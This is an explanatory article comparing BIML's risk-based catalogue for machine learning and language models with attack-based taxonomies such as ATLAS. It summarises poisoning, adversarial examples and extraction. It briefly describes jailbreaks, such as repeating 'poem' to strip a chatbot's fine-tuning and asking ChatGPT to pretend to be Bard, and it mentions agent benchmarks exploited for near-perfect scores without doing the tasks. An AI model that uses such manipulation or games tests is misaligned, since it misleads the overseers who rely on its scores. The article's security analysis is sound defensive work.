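# Risk-based and attack-based taxonomies for the security of machine learning and language models

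## Risks, attacks and the design of a machine learning system

A taxonomy of machine learning security classifies what can go wrong with the security of a machine learning system, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data and only partly from rules written by a programmer. Engineers use these taxonomies to design systems, testers to try to break them, and managers to decide what to fix first. The two main kinds are risk-based and attack-based. Risk-based taxonomies go through a system's design and list what could fail in each component, with or without an attacker. Attack-based taxonomies sort what adversaries do by goal, method and stage.

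The main risk-based work comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group that divides a generic system into nine components. Attack-based work includes a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a public catalogue called ATLAS, which the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes ATLAS as grouping attacks by the attacker's goals and methods and linking them to documented examples. Much of the vocabulary in both kinds of work comes from software security, where people have debated security holes and system design since the 1970s.

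### How developers build and use a model

To build a system that translates English into French, for example, developers first collect raw data, in this case pairs of sentences in the two languages, then clean it and convert it into a form the software can process. They divide the result into a training set, a validation set and a test set. A learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that its translations come closer to those in the examples. The developers use the validation set to tune the settings that the algorithm does not adjust itself and to check whether the model is merely memorising the training examples. They hold back the test set until training is over, then use it to estimate how well the model will translate new sentences.

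The reliability of that estimate depends on how the data are split. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, BIML's first report, warn that a test set too similar to the training data can hide memorisation, while one too unlike the inputs of daily use will not measure true performance. In either case, the developers put a weaker system into service than they think they have, even though nobody has attacked it.

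Once deployed, the model computes outputs from new inputs, a step called inference. Most systems are "offline", meaning their parameters stay fixed after training. An "online" system keeps learning from what its users send, so an attacker can gradually push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

Many developers take a model that somebody else has trained and train it further on their own, narrower task, which is called fine-tuning. For the general-purpose models behind chatbots, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a sequence in which developers collect and curate data, pre-train the model using large amounts of data and computing power, fine-tune it, and then monitor and update it after release. In practice the stages overlap, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

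A firm that wants a customer-service assistant can skip nearly all of this and pay for access to a supplier's language model. Its programmers write the software around the model. When a customer types a question, that software combines the firm's standing instructions, any documents it has looked up and the customer's own words into one text and sends it to the model. The model's reply goes back to the customer or triggers an action, such as a refund. The firm controls this software but usually cannot see the model's training data or parameters, so it inherits any weaknesses in the supplier's model.

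### The basic terms, on a share-trading website

A risk is a way a system could come to harm, weighed by how likely the harm is and how much damage it would do. *Architectural Risk Analysis* (McGraw, 2006), a chapter on reviewing software designs, calculates risk as probability times impact, using the example of a broker's website where customers sign in, trade shares and move money to their banks. Suppose an intruder can place trades in a customer's name, the back office always catches them, and undoing each one costs $150. At 100 such trades a year, the expected loss is $15,000, which McGraw says might be too little for a broker to worry about. The yearly count is usually a guess, so the result is less precise than it looks, and McGraw prefers to sort probabilities into high, medium and low.

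In McGraw's usage, a threat is a person who might do harm, such as a fraudster or a dishonest employee, and a vulnerability is the weakness that person would use. Software vulnerabilities come from bugs and flaws. A bug is a fault in code that was supposed to carry out a sound design, such as a wrong comparison sign that lets customers withdraw more than their daily limit. A flaw is a mistake in the design itself, such as failing to provide for signing customers out after a period of inactivity, and it can exist even if the programmers carried out the design perfectly. Peterson (2006) points out in *Bugs and flaws*, a post to a mailing list on secure coding, that a programmer can fix a bug on the spot, whereas the remedy for a flaw may belong in another part of the system. The distinction matters here because reading code line by line is a poor way to find a flaw, although some programmers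 treat the two words as synonyms.

A control is a measure that lowers a risk or blocks an attack, and an attack is a deliberate act that exploits one or more risks to compromise the system. McGraw and colleagues call an attack "a coordinated exploit of a set of risks". For example, a customer of the trading site might sign in on a public library's computer and leave without signing out. The next person to use the computer could then change the password and transfer the money. This theft would exploit two separate flaws, because the site neither closed the idle session nor required the old password before a sensitive step. Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014) describe both flaws, and the control for each, in *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws*. Either control could stop this thief. But if the site only closed idle sessions, an attacker who got into an open session another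 way could still exploit the missing password check, so blocking one attack does not remove all the risks behind it.

A real case has the same structure. Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University and a group of students examined an electronic voting machine made by Diebold, and McGraw reprints part of their analysis. Voters activated the machine with a smart card, which the machine deactivated after each vote. An attacker could make a card that ignored the deactivation command and keep voting. The machine also recorded a card's serial number only when the voter decided not to vote, so officials who noticed too many votes could not have told which ones to throw out.

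Other risks cause harm without an attacker. McGraw once reviewed a day-trading system at a company of a hundred people and found that only one of them knew how all of it worked. Losing that person would have stopped the business. As an example in machine learning, McGraw and colleagues relay a story that, in the early days of Google Translate, the software's own translations of web pages ended up in its training data. They call this a rumour in one passage and treat it as fact in another. The mechanism is plausible even if the story is false, and a list of attacks alone would have no obvious place for it.

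### From patching holes to reviewing designs

Computer security became a separate subject with the time-sharing machines of the 1960s, on which several people could run programs at once. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace how the US military responded. A panel led by the computer scientist Willis Ware published a report in 1970 that mostly described the problems. A second panel, led by the consultant James Anderson, reported in 1972 that "tiger teams", groups with official permission to try to break in, had succeeded every time. The panel thought that patching the holes the teams had used would be difficult, expensive and probably futile.

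Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who commissioned the second study, had taken part in such break-ins. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) explains why patching went badly. One target was Multics, an operating system with the best security design the team had met. Multics checked whether a user's request was permitted before carrying it out, but the user could swap in a different request between the two steps. The testers then planted a hidden entrance of fewer than ten instructions in the master copy at Honeywell, the manufacturer, and deleted the traces from the audit record. Honeywell distributed the altered copy to every Multics site. It produced a new version that corrected all the reported faults, but the team broke into that version through a fault the corrections had introduced.

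Schell concluded from this that new testers tend to find new holes even after earlier teams have found all they could, and that an enemy needs only one hole the designer failed to close. The evidence is a participant's account of selected cases, written to defend a research programme that the Air Force had just cancelled, though the Multics case is hard to dismiss. Schell's alternative was a "security kernel", a core through which every access to information must pass, small enough for evaluators to check against a mathematical model of what it should allow.

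Most commercial software was not built this way. MacKenzie and Pottinger record that the market undercut efforts to build such high-assurance systems. McGraw (1998), in *Testing for security during development*, describes companies that still sent in tiger teams after release and then patched whatever the teams had broken, a habit known as "penetrate and patch". Even when the field turned to the software itself, it focused on bugs first. As late as 2014, Arce and colleagues, a group convened by the IEEE Computer Society, thought the field had put quite a bit more effort into common bugs than into flaws.

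Architectural risk analysis was meant to address flaws. In McGraw's 2006 account, it begins with a one-page drawing of the whole system. For a typical order-processing site, the drawing has four layers: the customer's computer, a web server, an application server and a database. If encryption protects the customer's password only as far as the web server, the drawing shows that an eavesdropper further inside could still read the password, even though no line of code is wrong.

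Using the drawing, the analysts try known attacks against the design. They may use a checklist such as Microsoft's STRIDE (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). McGraw considers this very good for finding known problems but not very good for finding new ones. To find new ones, two or more analysts study the system separately and then explain to each other how it works. This method grew out of a 1998 review of smart-card software for Visa, in which none of the standard attacks obviously applied. The reviewers disagreed about how the system normally worked, and the security risks turned out to lie where they disagreed. The analysts also examine the outside software the system depends on and ask what happens if their assumptions about it fail. Finally, they rank the risks by probability and impact and recommend controls.

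The risk-based method already used a list of attacks as one of its inputs. McGraw admits that the method's weakness was its dependence on experts. Each team worked in its own way, and the results were hard to compare. One remedy is a written risk catalogue that later teams can reuse on other systems.

BIML carried the method over to machine learning because it saw penetrate and patch starting again, with researchers and journalists moving from one spectacular attack to the next. There was also a technical reason to begin with the design. In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw put the share of security risk that lies in a system's datasets at 60% or more, and the rest in the learning algorithm, the source code and other technical parts. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, a code review would miss most of the risk. The customer-service assistant described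 earlier would still have a security flaw even if its code were written carefully. It sends its owner's instructions and a stranger's document to the model as one text, and this design breaks one of the ten rules that Arce and colleagues set down in 2014, which was to keep data strictly separate from instructions.

### What a taxonomy is for

The simplest use of a taxonomy is to give people a common language, which security has often lacked. Microsoft used the name "threat modelling" for working out what could go wrong in a particular system and what to do about it. That is now the usual meaning, but McGraw objected that the company was using "threat" where everybody else would say "risk". According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, a review of BIML's 2020 report, there is little value in fighting over the words. That seems right, as long as two teams comparing their findings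 know what each means by "threat".

Taxonomies also help people to find problems, rank them and plan tests, but these tasks have different requirements. A short prompt like STRIDE works well for finding problems in a meeting because a team can keep all six headings in mind. BIML's list has 78 specific risks, and Shostack + Friends Blog describes it as more like a library than a mnemonic or checklist. Ranking requires an estimate of likelihood and damage for the system in question. Testers need an action to carry out, and a risk such as "data sources are not trustworthy" does not give them one, though it may be important.

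ATLAS makes the same trade-off in the opposite direction. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) says it gives red teams, the testers who play the attacker, a detailed vocabulary. An engineer can use it to identify a membership inference attack, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, but gets no guidance on turning that finding into a probable financial loss. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a similar judgement, that ATLAS is a strong tool for threat intelligence but not a scoring framework. Cisco (2025) adds that ATLAS does not prescribe controls. All three works propose their own frameworks, which is a motive for finding gaps in ATLAS, but a catalogue of attacker behaviour could be expected to have these gaps.

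Proponents of the risk-based approach argue that engineers should start with the system's design, because they can find faults that nobody has exploited yet and failures that involve no attacker. Proponents of the attack-based approach start instead with what adversaries do, because defenders can recognise a described attack and testers can reproduce it.

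## The case for starting from risks: BIML's analysis of a generic system

BIML began by classifying attacks. In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019) sorted the known attacks into six categories, by whether the attacker manipulates a system or extracts information from it, and by whether the target is the training data, the input or the model. They hoped that facts about attacks on working systems would help engineers compare designs. In their view, though, most earlier research either studied particular attacks on running systems or asked how to protect a system already built. They encouraged that work, but they wanted a way to secure a machine learning system while its engineers are still designing it. BIML published the resulting risk analysis in January 2020.

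### Nine components

An architectural risk analysis normally starts from a drawing of one particular system, but McGraw and colleagues drew a generic one. Although they agree that every design deserves its own analysis, they expected nearly any real system to share the generic system's risks, so an engineer could start from their list. The drawing has nine components, with arrows showing how information flows between them. Five are collections: raw data in the world, datasets, inputs, the model and outputs. The other four are processes: dataset assembly, the learning algorithm, evaluation and the inference algorithm, which runs the finished model on new inputs.

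BIML's worked example is Google's Neural Machine Translation model, which the public uses through Google Translate. The table shows their mapping and the number of risks the 2020 text lists for each component.

| Component | In Google's translation system | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Internal Google datasets, with sources that include Wikipedia articles and news sites | 13 |
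| 2. Dataset assembly | Software that pairs sentences in two languages and splits words into smaller pieces | 8 |
| 3. Datasets | A training set and a test set of sentence pairs | 7 |
| 4. Learning algorithm | Two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, with an attention module | 11 |
| 5. Evaluation | Training until the test-set scores on BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, are consistent | 7 |
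| 6. Inputs | Sentences in the source language | 5 |
| 7. Model | Millions of learned parameters, plus the settings that training does not adjust | 5 |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The interface that everyone knows as Google Translate | 6 |
| 9. Outputs | Sentences in the target language | 7 |
| Whole system | (no counterpart in the mapping) | 10 |

McGraw and colleagues stop there and leave the risk analysis of Google's system as a straightforward exercise. An analyst would start by asking how much of the raw data a hostile editor could influence, since anyone can edit Wikipedia. The evaluation step also has a subtler problem. If training continues until the test-set scores settle, as BIML describes, the test set influences when training stops, so its scores are no longer an independent estimate of quality. BIML does not mention this, although it warns about misleading evaluation in several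 entries of its list.

### What could go wrong in each one

For each component, the group asked what could fail. It gave every risk a label with the component, a number and a short name, such as raw:8:looping. The published total is 78, but the 2020 text prints 79 entries because two risks of the inference algorithm both have the number 3. McGraw (2023), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, a set of slides with the same title as the 2019 article, counts only five inference risks, which brings the total to 78. A few cross-references are also wrong. For example, the control for training and test sets that differ too much has the number of the entry on storage. These errors are a nuisance because the catalogue's users will cite entries by label.

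Raw data has the most entries. One concerns metadata, the information that accompanies a file. Suppose a team trains a program to tell dogs from cats and gives it the camera settings along with each picture. If the dogs come from high-resolution stock photographs and the cats from Facebook memes, the program may learn to use the settings and ignore the animal. It would still pass a test on pictures from the same two sources. Another entry concerns European privacy law, which may oblige a company to delete somebody's data after training has worked them into the model's parameters. Removing them is hard without retraining the model from scratch, which is expensive and often infeasible. Neither problem requires an attacker, and neither does looping, the feedback in the Google Translate story. BIML lists looping under raw data, inputs and outputs because a system's output can return to it by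 more than one route.

McGraw and colleagues list data poisoning under datasets, but they point out that an attacker can tamper with any of the first three components, or with all of them in a coordinated way. They want engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. A malicious labeler of satellite photographs could simply count every tank as two, and the model would learn to do the same. Dataset assembly can also go wrong by accident. Software that converts Spanish text to ASCII, an old character set designed for English, removes the accents before the text reaches the model.

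BIML lists reproducibility among the risks of the learning algorithm. Researchers often leave critical details out of their reports, and the same training run can produce dramatically different results on a different graphics processor, even one with supposedly identical specifications. Academics also tend to tune their own method until it beats an older one that they tuned less carefully. A firm that chooses an algorithm because of such a result will trust the algorithm too much. BIML also lists confidentiality as a risk. The k-nearest-neighbours method classifies a new case by comparing it with stored examples, so a hospital that used it would have to keep patients' records on the same server that answers queries.

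The best-known evaluation risk is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. Such a model does badly on new inputs and is easier to attack. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model go wrong, such as a stop sign that the model takes for a speed limit sign. If a model is overfitted, an attacker may find an adversarial example close to a training example. BIML's approach depends on this kind of link, in which an ordinary engineering fault creates a security hole.

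The remaining components cover the system in use. An attacker may pass off a sabotaged model as a useful one for others to build on, copy a model by studying its answers, or intercept the system's output and change it before it reaches users. The changed output may attract little suspicion because nobody fully understands how the model reaches its answers. One inference risk exists even without tampering, because people who query somebody else's model reveal their interests to its owner.

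After examining the components, McGraw and colleagues looked for risks that appear only in the system as a whole, and found ten. One is overconfidence. A model may have a known error rate, but once its answers feed into a larger system, people start to treat them as facts and stop checking them, which makes an attack on the model less likely to be noticed. People can also trust a model too little, as when staff learn to ignore an intrusion detector that raises too many false alarms. An analyst who looked only at the detector might find that it met its specification and miss that staff were ignoring it.

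Most of the component lists end with controls. Some are specific. For example, overlapping sensors of different kinds make it harder for an attacker to control all of a system's sensor input, and periodically resetting an online model to a known state limits how long an attacker has to retrain it. Others give little guidance, such as the advice to protect data sources "if you can". Only 18 of the 79 entries have a control of their own, and BIML attaches none to the outputs or to the whole system. McGraw's defence, in Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, is that identifying the risks is "more than half the battle", since designers can then work around them. That may be true for a team with a security engineer, but a team without one gets no specific remedy for 61 of the entries.

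### The top ten

McGraw and colleagues then picked the ten risks they believed to be most important. In order, these are:

1. adversarial examples
2. data poisoning
3. online system manipulation, in which an attacker gradually retrains a system that is still learning
4. transfer learning attacks, which reach a fine-tuned model through the base model underneath
5. data confidentiality
6. data trustworthiness
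7. reproducibility
8. overfitting
9. encoding integrity, meaning faults that enter when engineers select, filter or convert the data
10. output integrity

McGraw and colleagues chose the ten risks by judgement, and they offer no scores, incident counts or estimates of loss to support the order. They say that some of the risks involve an attacker's deliberate acts, that others involve a fault that well-meaning engineers built into the design, and that both kinds are equally valid.

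The ranking fits this principle rather badly. Adversarial examples come first, although BIML complains that they get so much attention that people overlook every other risk. The top five risks all involve attacks. McGraw covered only those five in full when he presented the work to wider audiences, in Dark Reading and later in slides, so anyone who learned of the analysis that way would have seen something close to a list of attacks. None of the ten whole-system risks made the top ten, even though finding them was a separate step of the method.

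### Why data come before the algorithm

BIML's boldest claim is that data matter more to the security of a machine learning system than the learning algorithm does. Because the system learns its behaviour from examples, anyone who can change the examples can change the behaviour without changing the code. Many of those examples come from public sources that the developer doesn't control. An attacker can alter them there before training starts, and protecting the finished system will not undo the effect.

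McGraw and colleagues compare data to money. A bank holds more cash than a convenience store, but robbers prefer the store because it has fewer guards. In this analogy, the finished model, protected by a login page and monitoring, is the bank, and the websites that supplied its training text are convenience stores. BIML wants engineers to find these less protected sources and defend them better. Training also puts some of the data inside the model. Once a model has been trained on medical records, it contains some of their contents, and a thief may be able to extract them by asking the right questions, without breaking into the database.

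The 2019 article adds a reason related to testing. McGraw and colleagues observe that the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a good score on it guarantees nothing about inputs from a different source. An attacker crafting an adversarial example looks for inputs on which nobody has checked the model's behaviour, but a change of season or a new type of camera could also produce such inputs by accident. One of the defences McGraw and colleagues propose works in both cases. Software can score each input for how typical it is of the training data and, when the score is low, warn the operator that the model's output is unreliable.

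These arguments are good, but they do not show how large the difference is. The three data components have 28 entries in total, and the learning algorithm has 11. Of the 16 entries that BIML cites in its top ten, eight belong to the data components. These counts mostly reflect how finely BIML divided each subject. They cannot support McGraw's estimate that datasets account for 60% or more of the risk, and BIML does not use them that way.

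### Principles for attacks nobody has seen yet

A list of risks is limited by what its writers could imagine, and the second part of the 2020 analysis tries to make up for this with ten design principles. They are based on a 1975 paper on protecting information by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (BIML's text says 1972), as adapted by John Viega and McGraw for their 2001 book *Building Secure Software*. The principles are to secure the weakest link, practise defence in depth, fail securely, grant the least privilege, compartmentalise, keep it simple, promote privacy, remember that hiding secrets is hard, be reluctant to trust, and use community resources. Nicolas Papernot, a researcher in machine learning security, had already applied Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to machine learning, but he focused on running systems, while BIML wanted to apply them to design.

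A sound design is meant to limit the damage even from an attack that nobody has yet invented. If a hospital trains a model on patients' records, least privilege means that the system loses access to the records as soon as training ends, because it no longer needs them. The model itself still contains traces of the records, so defence in depth calls for more layers. The hospital could remove names and other identifying details before training. It could also keep a history of each user's queries and refuse a question that, together with earlier ones, would expose a patient. The hospital can take all of these measures without knowing which extraction technique an attacker will use.

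Some principles are awkward to apply. Failing securely seems to mean that a classifier should admit when it is unsure. Many systems do this by attaching a confidence score to each answer, but an attacker can alter an input a little at a time and watch the score to see which changes bring the model closer to a mistake. McGraw and colleagues suggest withholding low-confidence results from untrusted users, but concede that this makes the system harder for honest users to use correctly. Keeping the system simple is harder still, because machine learning relies on complicated mathematics and more data than any engineer could read. Compartments can also be misleading. Engineers often package a whole machine learning pipeline in one software container, which looks tidy on a diagram but puts no barrier between the parts inside.

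The principles also conflict with one another. The query history that protects the hospital's patients also contains sensitive information, and BIML warns that logging everything creates a privacy risk. McGraw and colleagues say that following all ten principles guarantees nothing, and they report no case in which a system built on them withstood an attack its designers had not expected. Support for the principles comes from decades of experience with ordinary software. It seems reasonable to expect some of that experience to apply to machine learning, though how much is unknown.

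### The argument over the word "adversarial"

Researchers usually call this field "adversarial machine learning". McGraw objects that the name implies an attacker who does the hard work, when some security risks need no attacker and insecure systems invite attacks anyway. BIML prefers "machine learning security". The choice of name affects what people think they are supposed to fix.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from what people wrote on Twitter and was soon posting racist messages, so Microsoft shut it down. In 2019 McGraw and colleagues classed this as an attack in which internet trolls had manipulated the training data. In 2020 BIML listed Tay under the whole-system risk of bad publicity, and McGraw told Dark Reading that the bot had simply learned what it was like to be on Twitter. Both accounts can be true, but a company that sees the episode only as an attack may respond by blocking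 the trolls, and Tay could have picked up the same language from users who weren't trying to corrupt it. The flaw was letting unchecked public text retrain the bot, and a design that avoided this would have been safer in either case. An attack list with an entry for data poisoning could also have led a careful team to the same change.

The argument rests on McGraw and colleagues' view that security is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and not to any one part. They also hold that an unreliable and fragile system cannot be secure. On this view, testers who try known attacks without success learn only that those attacks fail. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw is scathing about anyone who would try the known attacks on a new system, find nothing and declare it secure.

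BIML still holds this view. Its *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares AI security today to software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing and on buffer overflows, a common type of coding bug. BIML says most security people are still talking about red teaming and about prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The comparison is appealing, and McGraw draws on first-hand experience of that period, but it is an analogy made by people whose earlier careers were in the remedy they now recommend. Reviewers of ordinary software could also read the code and work out what it would do, which nobody can yet do with a large neural network.

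### Objections and replies

Adam Shostack, the threat-modelling specialist behind the Shostack + Friends Blog, welcomed the analysis as an important step but described problems with using it. The raw data list has separate entries for confidentiality and storage, and it is hard to say which covers a stolen file. The entries also mix things an attacker might do, things that might go wrong, and the consequences. Several names are puzzling. BIML files tampering with input data under "trustworthiness", and "encoding integrity" is largely about whether the data represent the problem.

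Shostack considered these challenges, not fatal flaws. Some overlap may be unavoidable, because the same data pass through several components and the same weakness turns up more than once. Shostack accepts that if BIML had also analysed the arrows in its diagram, the entries might have been more distinct, but there would have been more repetition. The mixture of causes and consequences is harder to excuse. Adversarial examples have an entry under inputs, and the wrong answers they produce have another under outputs. A manager who ranked the entries one by one would count this problem twice, and might pay for two remedies when the first would have been enough.

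Shostack questioned the length of BIML's list, wondering whether senior engineers were expected to sit down and discuss all 78 risks. McGraw and colleagues admit that the list is "somewhat dauntingly large" but say that it becomes useful in practice. A team can work through one component at a time, and a firm whose model never learns from its users can skip the entries on online learning. Short lists can also leave analysts with many threats to consider. Analysts typically apply STRIDE's six headings across a diagram of the system, and *TRACE* (2026), a survey of threat-modelling methods, notes that the number of threats becomes very large on any diagram of real complexity. With BIML's list, analysts at least know the number of risks in advance.

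Shostack concluded that BIML had produced an analysis and not an analytic tool, though somebody could build a tool around its core. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, did so. *Securing ML/AI Systems and Applications* (Aouad, 2023) explains that the software adapts BIML's nine stages of a machine learning system into components that users can place in a diagram. In Aouad's example, a trading firm draws a system that learns from past market data and tests its suggestions in a simulator before anyone trades on them. The software then generates threats and countermeasures for each part, so users don't have to read the whole catalogue. Dark Reading's *IriusRisk Brings Threat Modeling to Machine Learning* adds that users of the company's community edition also get the library.

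This answers Shostack's point directly, but it is weak evidence that the catalogue works well. IriusRisk appointed McGraw to chair its technical advisory board, on which Shostack was already an adviser, so the company was not a disinterested customer. Aouad does not report whether teams that used the library found more problems than teams that did not. Shostack had suggested this kind of trial, and predicted that the document would suit specialists in machine learning security better than ordinary engineers or general security staff.

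A more basic complaint is that the entries are not really risks, if a risk is a possible harm weighed by its likelihood and severity, because BIML estimates neither. The best reply is that BIML could not have estimated these for a generic system. Poisoned data are a serious worry for a spam filter that learns from strangers' emails but a small one for a factory sensor trained on the owner's own measurements. Practitioners seem to think this way too. In the survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), participants judged the relevance of every attack by asking whether it made sense in a particular application or use. STRIDE does not rank threats either, and *TRACE* reports that DREAD, the scoring scheme that accompanied it, fell out of use because its scores were too subjective.

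Later methods attempt the estimate once there is a real system to examine. *FRAME* (2025) automates it for attacks on machine learning, taking into account the attacker's skills and resources and the possible impact on the target. BIML's users have to make the estimate themselves. If likelihood depends on the system, no ranking can be right for all systems, so it is safer to read BIML's top ten as suggestions about where to look first.

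The last objection is that much of the list is ordinary engineering advice presented as security. BIML acknowledges that a number of its risks have as much to do with solid engineering as with stopping attacks, but argues that the two are inseparable. This is convincing for some entries, because overfitting gives attackers an easier target and overconfidence makes their work harder to notice. Other entries have no such link. For example, BIML warns that some learning algorithms may oscillate and never settle on a solution, but it describes no way for an attacker to benefit from this and no harm beyond a model that fails to train. Developers would normally notice that before release, so a security team short of time can reasonably leave it to them.

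## Extending the risk catalogue to large language models

In January 2024 McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett applied the generic risk list of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) to large language models in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to the *BIML Results* page, the analysis was meant to show that engineers can adapt the 78 generic risks to one kind of machine learning, and to give a detailed account of what can go wrong with language models. The new list has 81 risks.

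The 2020 analysis suited engineers who could examine and change every part of a system. Few people who build on language models can do that, and much of the 2024 report is about the consequences.

### Four components inside the supplier's model

A language model still has all nine components of the generic system, but the same people no longer control all of them. A firm that trains its own spam filter chooses the data, the algorithm and the tests. If it builds a customer-service assistant on a supplier's model, the supplier has already made those choices, including how to divide the data and how to judge when training is finished. In Decipher's *Q&A*, McGraw recalls the group noticing that "four of the components just got put in a black box".

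A language model acquires its behaviour in stages, and McGraw described three of them to Farrow. The first is pretraining, which BIML calls auto-association. The algorithm learns which pieces of text tend to follow others. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use far more of it than people could read. The risks at this stage come largely from the amount of text. Web text contains mistakes, noise and some deliberate poison, and developers don't have time to clean it all. The model also builds its own internal representation of the text, which people find very hard to interpret.

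In fine-tuning, the supplier gives the model sample inputs and the desired outputs, and training adjusts the parameters to match. People must decide which answers are right, so their mistakes and preferences can enter the model too. Fine-tuning also leaves much of the earlier training in place. McGraw mentions a well-known trick in which entering the word "poem" a thousand times made a chatbot lose its fine-tuned behaviour and return to something like plain text prediction.

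McGraw counts prompting as a third stage of learning, in which the supplier puts its own instructions before the user's text. This is a loose use of "learning", because the model's parameters stay fixed and the instructions have an effect only while they remain in its input. A supplier can therefore rewrite a bad instruction in minutes, whereas removing the effects of bad training data may require retraining the model.

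The typical risk of prompting is that the user's input reaches the model through the same channel as the supplier's instructions and can override them. In McGraw's example, ChatGPT refused to talk like a pirate until it was asked to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot. Prompting also happens both inside and outside the black box, since the supplier writes instructions that the buyer may never see and the buyer then adds its own.

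### What changed between the two lists

The totals differ by only three, but that is a poor guide to how much BIML changed. Some entries survived almost word for word, while others kept their mechanism and became far more important. In their March 2024 interview, McGraw and Farrow discussed seven of the ten risks that BIML ranks highest:

- **Recursive pollution:** Language models produce wrong text, which ends up on the web and in the training data of later models.
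- **Data debt:** Developers train on datasets too big to check, and whatever is wrong with the data becomes part of the model.
- **Improper use:** People apply a language model to work for which predicting words is the wrong method. The example in the interview is medicine.
- **Prompt manipulation:** A user words a request so that the model does something its supplier tried to prevent.
- **Poison in the data:** Harmful material gets into the training set. McGraw's example is text from 4chan, an anonymous message board.
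- **Data ownership:** The training data belong to other people, who may sue, and the model may reproduce their work.
- **Encoding integrity:** The way software cuts up and represents text before and during training can bias the model.

Recursive pollution is first on BIML's list. In 2020 it was the eighth entry under raw data, called "looping", and did not make the top ten. In a 2023 column, reposted as CISO2CISO's *Expert Insight*, BIML quoted that entry and asked what would happen once AI models had written most of the text that developers can easily collect. The Google Translate story involved one system taking in its own mistakes, whereas any supplier's mistakes on the public web can reach every other supplier.

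McGraw uses a bell curve to explain the mechanism to Decipher. Training favours what is common in the data, so a model's output has more of the middle of the curve and less of the tails. A second model trained on that output starts with thinner tails and thins them further. In medicine, McGraw says, the tails hold the things that experts argue about. This loss of variety is a different problem from the spread of errors, although BIML uses the same name for both. Generated text could be entirely true and still crowd out rare cases, so a supplier that filtered out false statements would address only part of the risk. McGraw was already suspicious of any web data collected after 2021, and cites experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues.

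Data poisoning ranked second in BIML's 2020 list. When training text comes from millions of websites, even the supplier would struggle to tell what fraction an attacker could control, and the buyer has no way to tell. The 2024 list adds data debt, which requires no attacker. The developer benefits immediately from skipping checks on the data but faces problems later. McGraw told Decipher that there was not much horrible material in the training data, but there was some. BIML therefore needs to show that small amounts of such material can do real damage, which depends on experiments with poisoned models.

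Data ownership grew out of a raw-data entry called "legal", which covered copyrighted text, material that is illegal to possess, and the deletion of personal data. By 2024, writers and companies were suing AI developers. Farrow had seen the security researcher Nicholas Carlini demonstrate the extraction of almost exact copies of paintings from image models, and McGraw replied that Carlini had done it with text as well. Such extraction connects copyright and privacy, which a company might assign to different departments. It can give a novelist evidence for a lawsuit if the model reproduces the novel, or reduce a patient's privacy if the model reproduces a medical record.

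Prompt manipulation is the closest counterpart of adversarial examples, which ranked first in the 2020 top ten. An attacker usually has to calculate an adversarial example, but rewording a request can be enough to manipulate a chatbot, so many more people can try. Another risk in the top ten, that users gradually retrain an online system such as Tay, has become less direct because an ordinary conversation with a language model does not change its parameters. The supplier might still save conversations and train a later model on them, which would let an attacker influence that model, though more slowly.

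The reproducibility problem has also changed. In 2020 BIML blamed vague papers and unpredictable hardware, which careful researchers could do something about. In an interview with Farrow, McGraw instead blames the cost of training. Testing whether cleaner data produce a safer model would ideally mean training two models that differ only in their data, which McGraw says would cost over $100 million. Smaller models are much cheaper to compare, but McGraw believes that something important changed between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and nobody knew at what size, so results from small models might not carry over. BIML's own advice to clean up the data assumes the result of an experiment that it says hardly anyone can afford. McGraw also asks in the interview what "clean" would mean.

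### The 23 black-box risks

BIML places 23 of the 81 risks inside the supplier's foundation model, where users can neither see nor manage them. Whether a risk belongs in this group depends on whether the supplier or a user is assessing it. A malicious page in the training data is a black-box risk for a firm that rents the model, but an ordinary data risk for the supplier, whose engineers could in principle find and delete it.

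Suppose an insurer is choosing between models from two suppliers to answer questions about claims. It would like to know whether either model was trained on forums full of bad legal advice, how much of the training text came from other models, and what tests the supplier ran before release. It could question both models for weeks without finding out. A good answer in a trial also doesn't guarantee a good one later, because the same words can bring different replies from the same model. McGraw, speaking to Decipher, attributes this variation to the slipperiness of natural language, but a more direct cause is that the software usually chooses among likely next words partly at random.

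The jmason.ie weblog post *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024) quotes at length from the report of the same title, in which BIML found no useful metrics for comparing models and little data on which model suits which purpose. The insurer still has to choose a model, and in doing so it also accepts the supplier's decisions about risk. McGraw says in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) that these decisions are made "on your behalf without you even knowing what the risks are".

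Buyers now have many more published test scores. BIML argued in May 2026 that these benchmarks are fundamentally broken, because publishing a test contaminates it and because the tests measure narrow performance. It cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who showed that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing any tasks. This is good evidence that a high score can be worthless, but it does not rule out private tests on the buyer's own cases, which would be sensible for the insurer to run.

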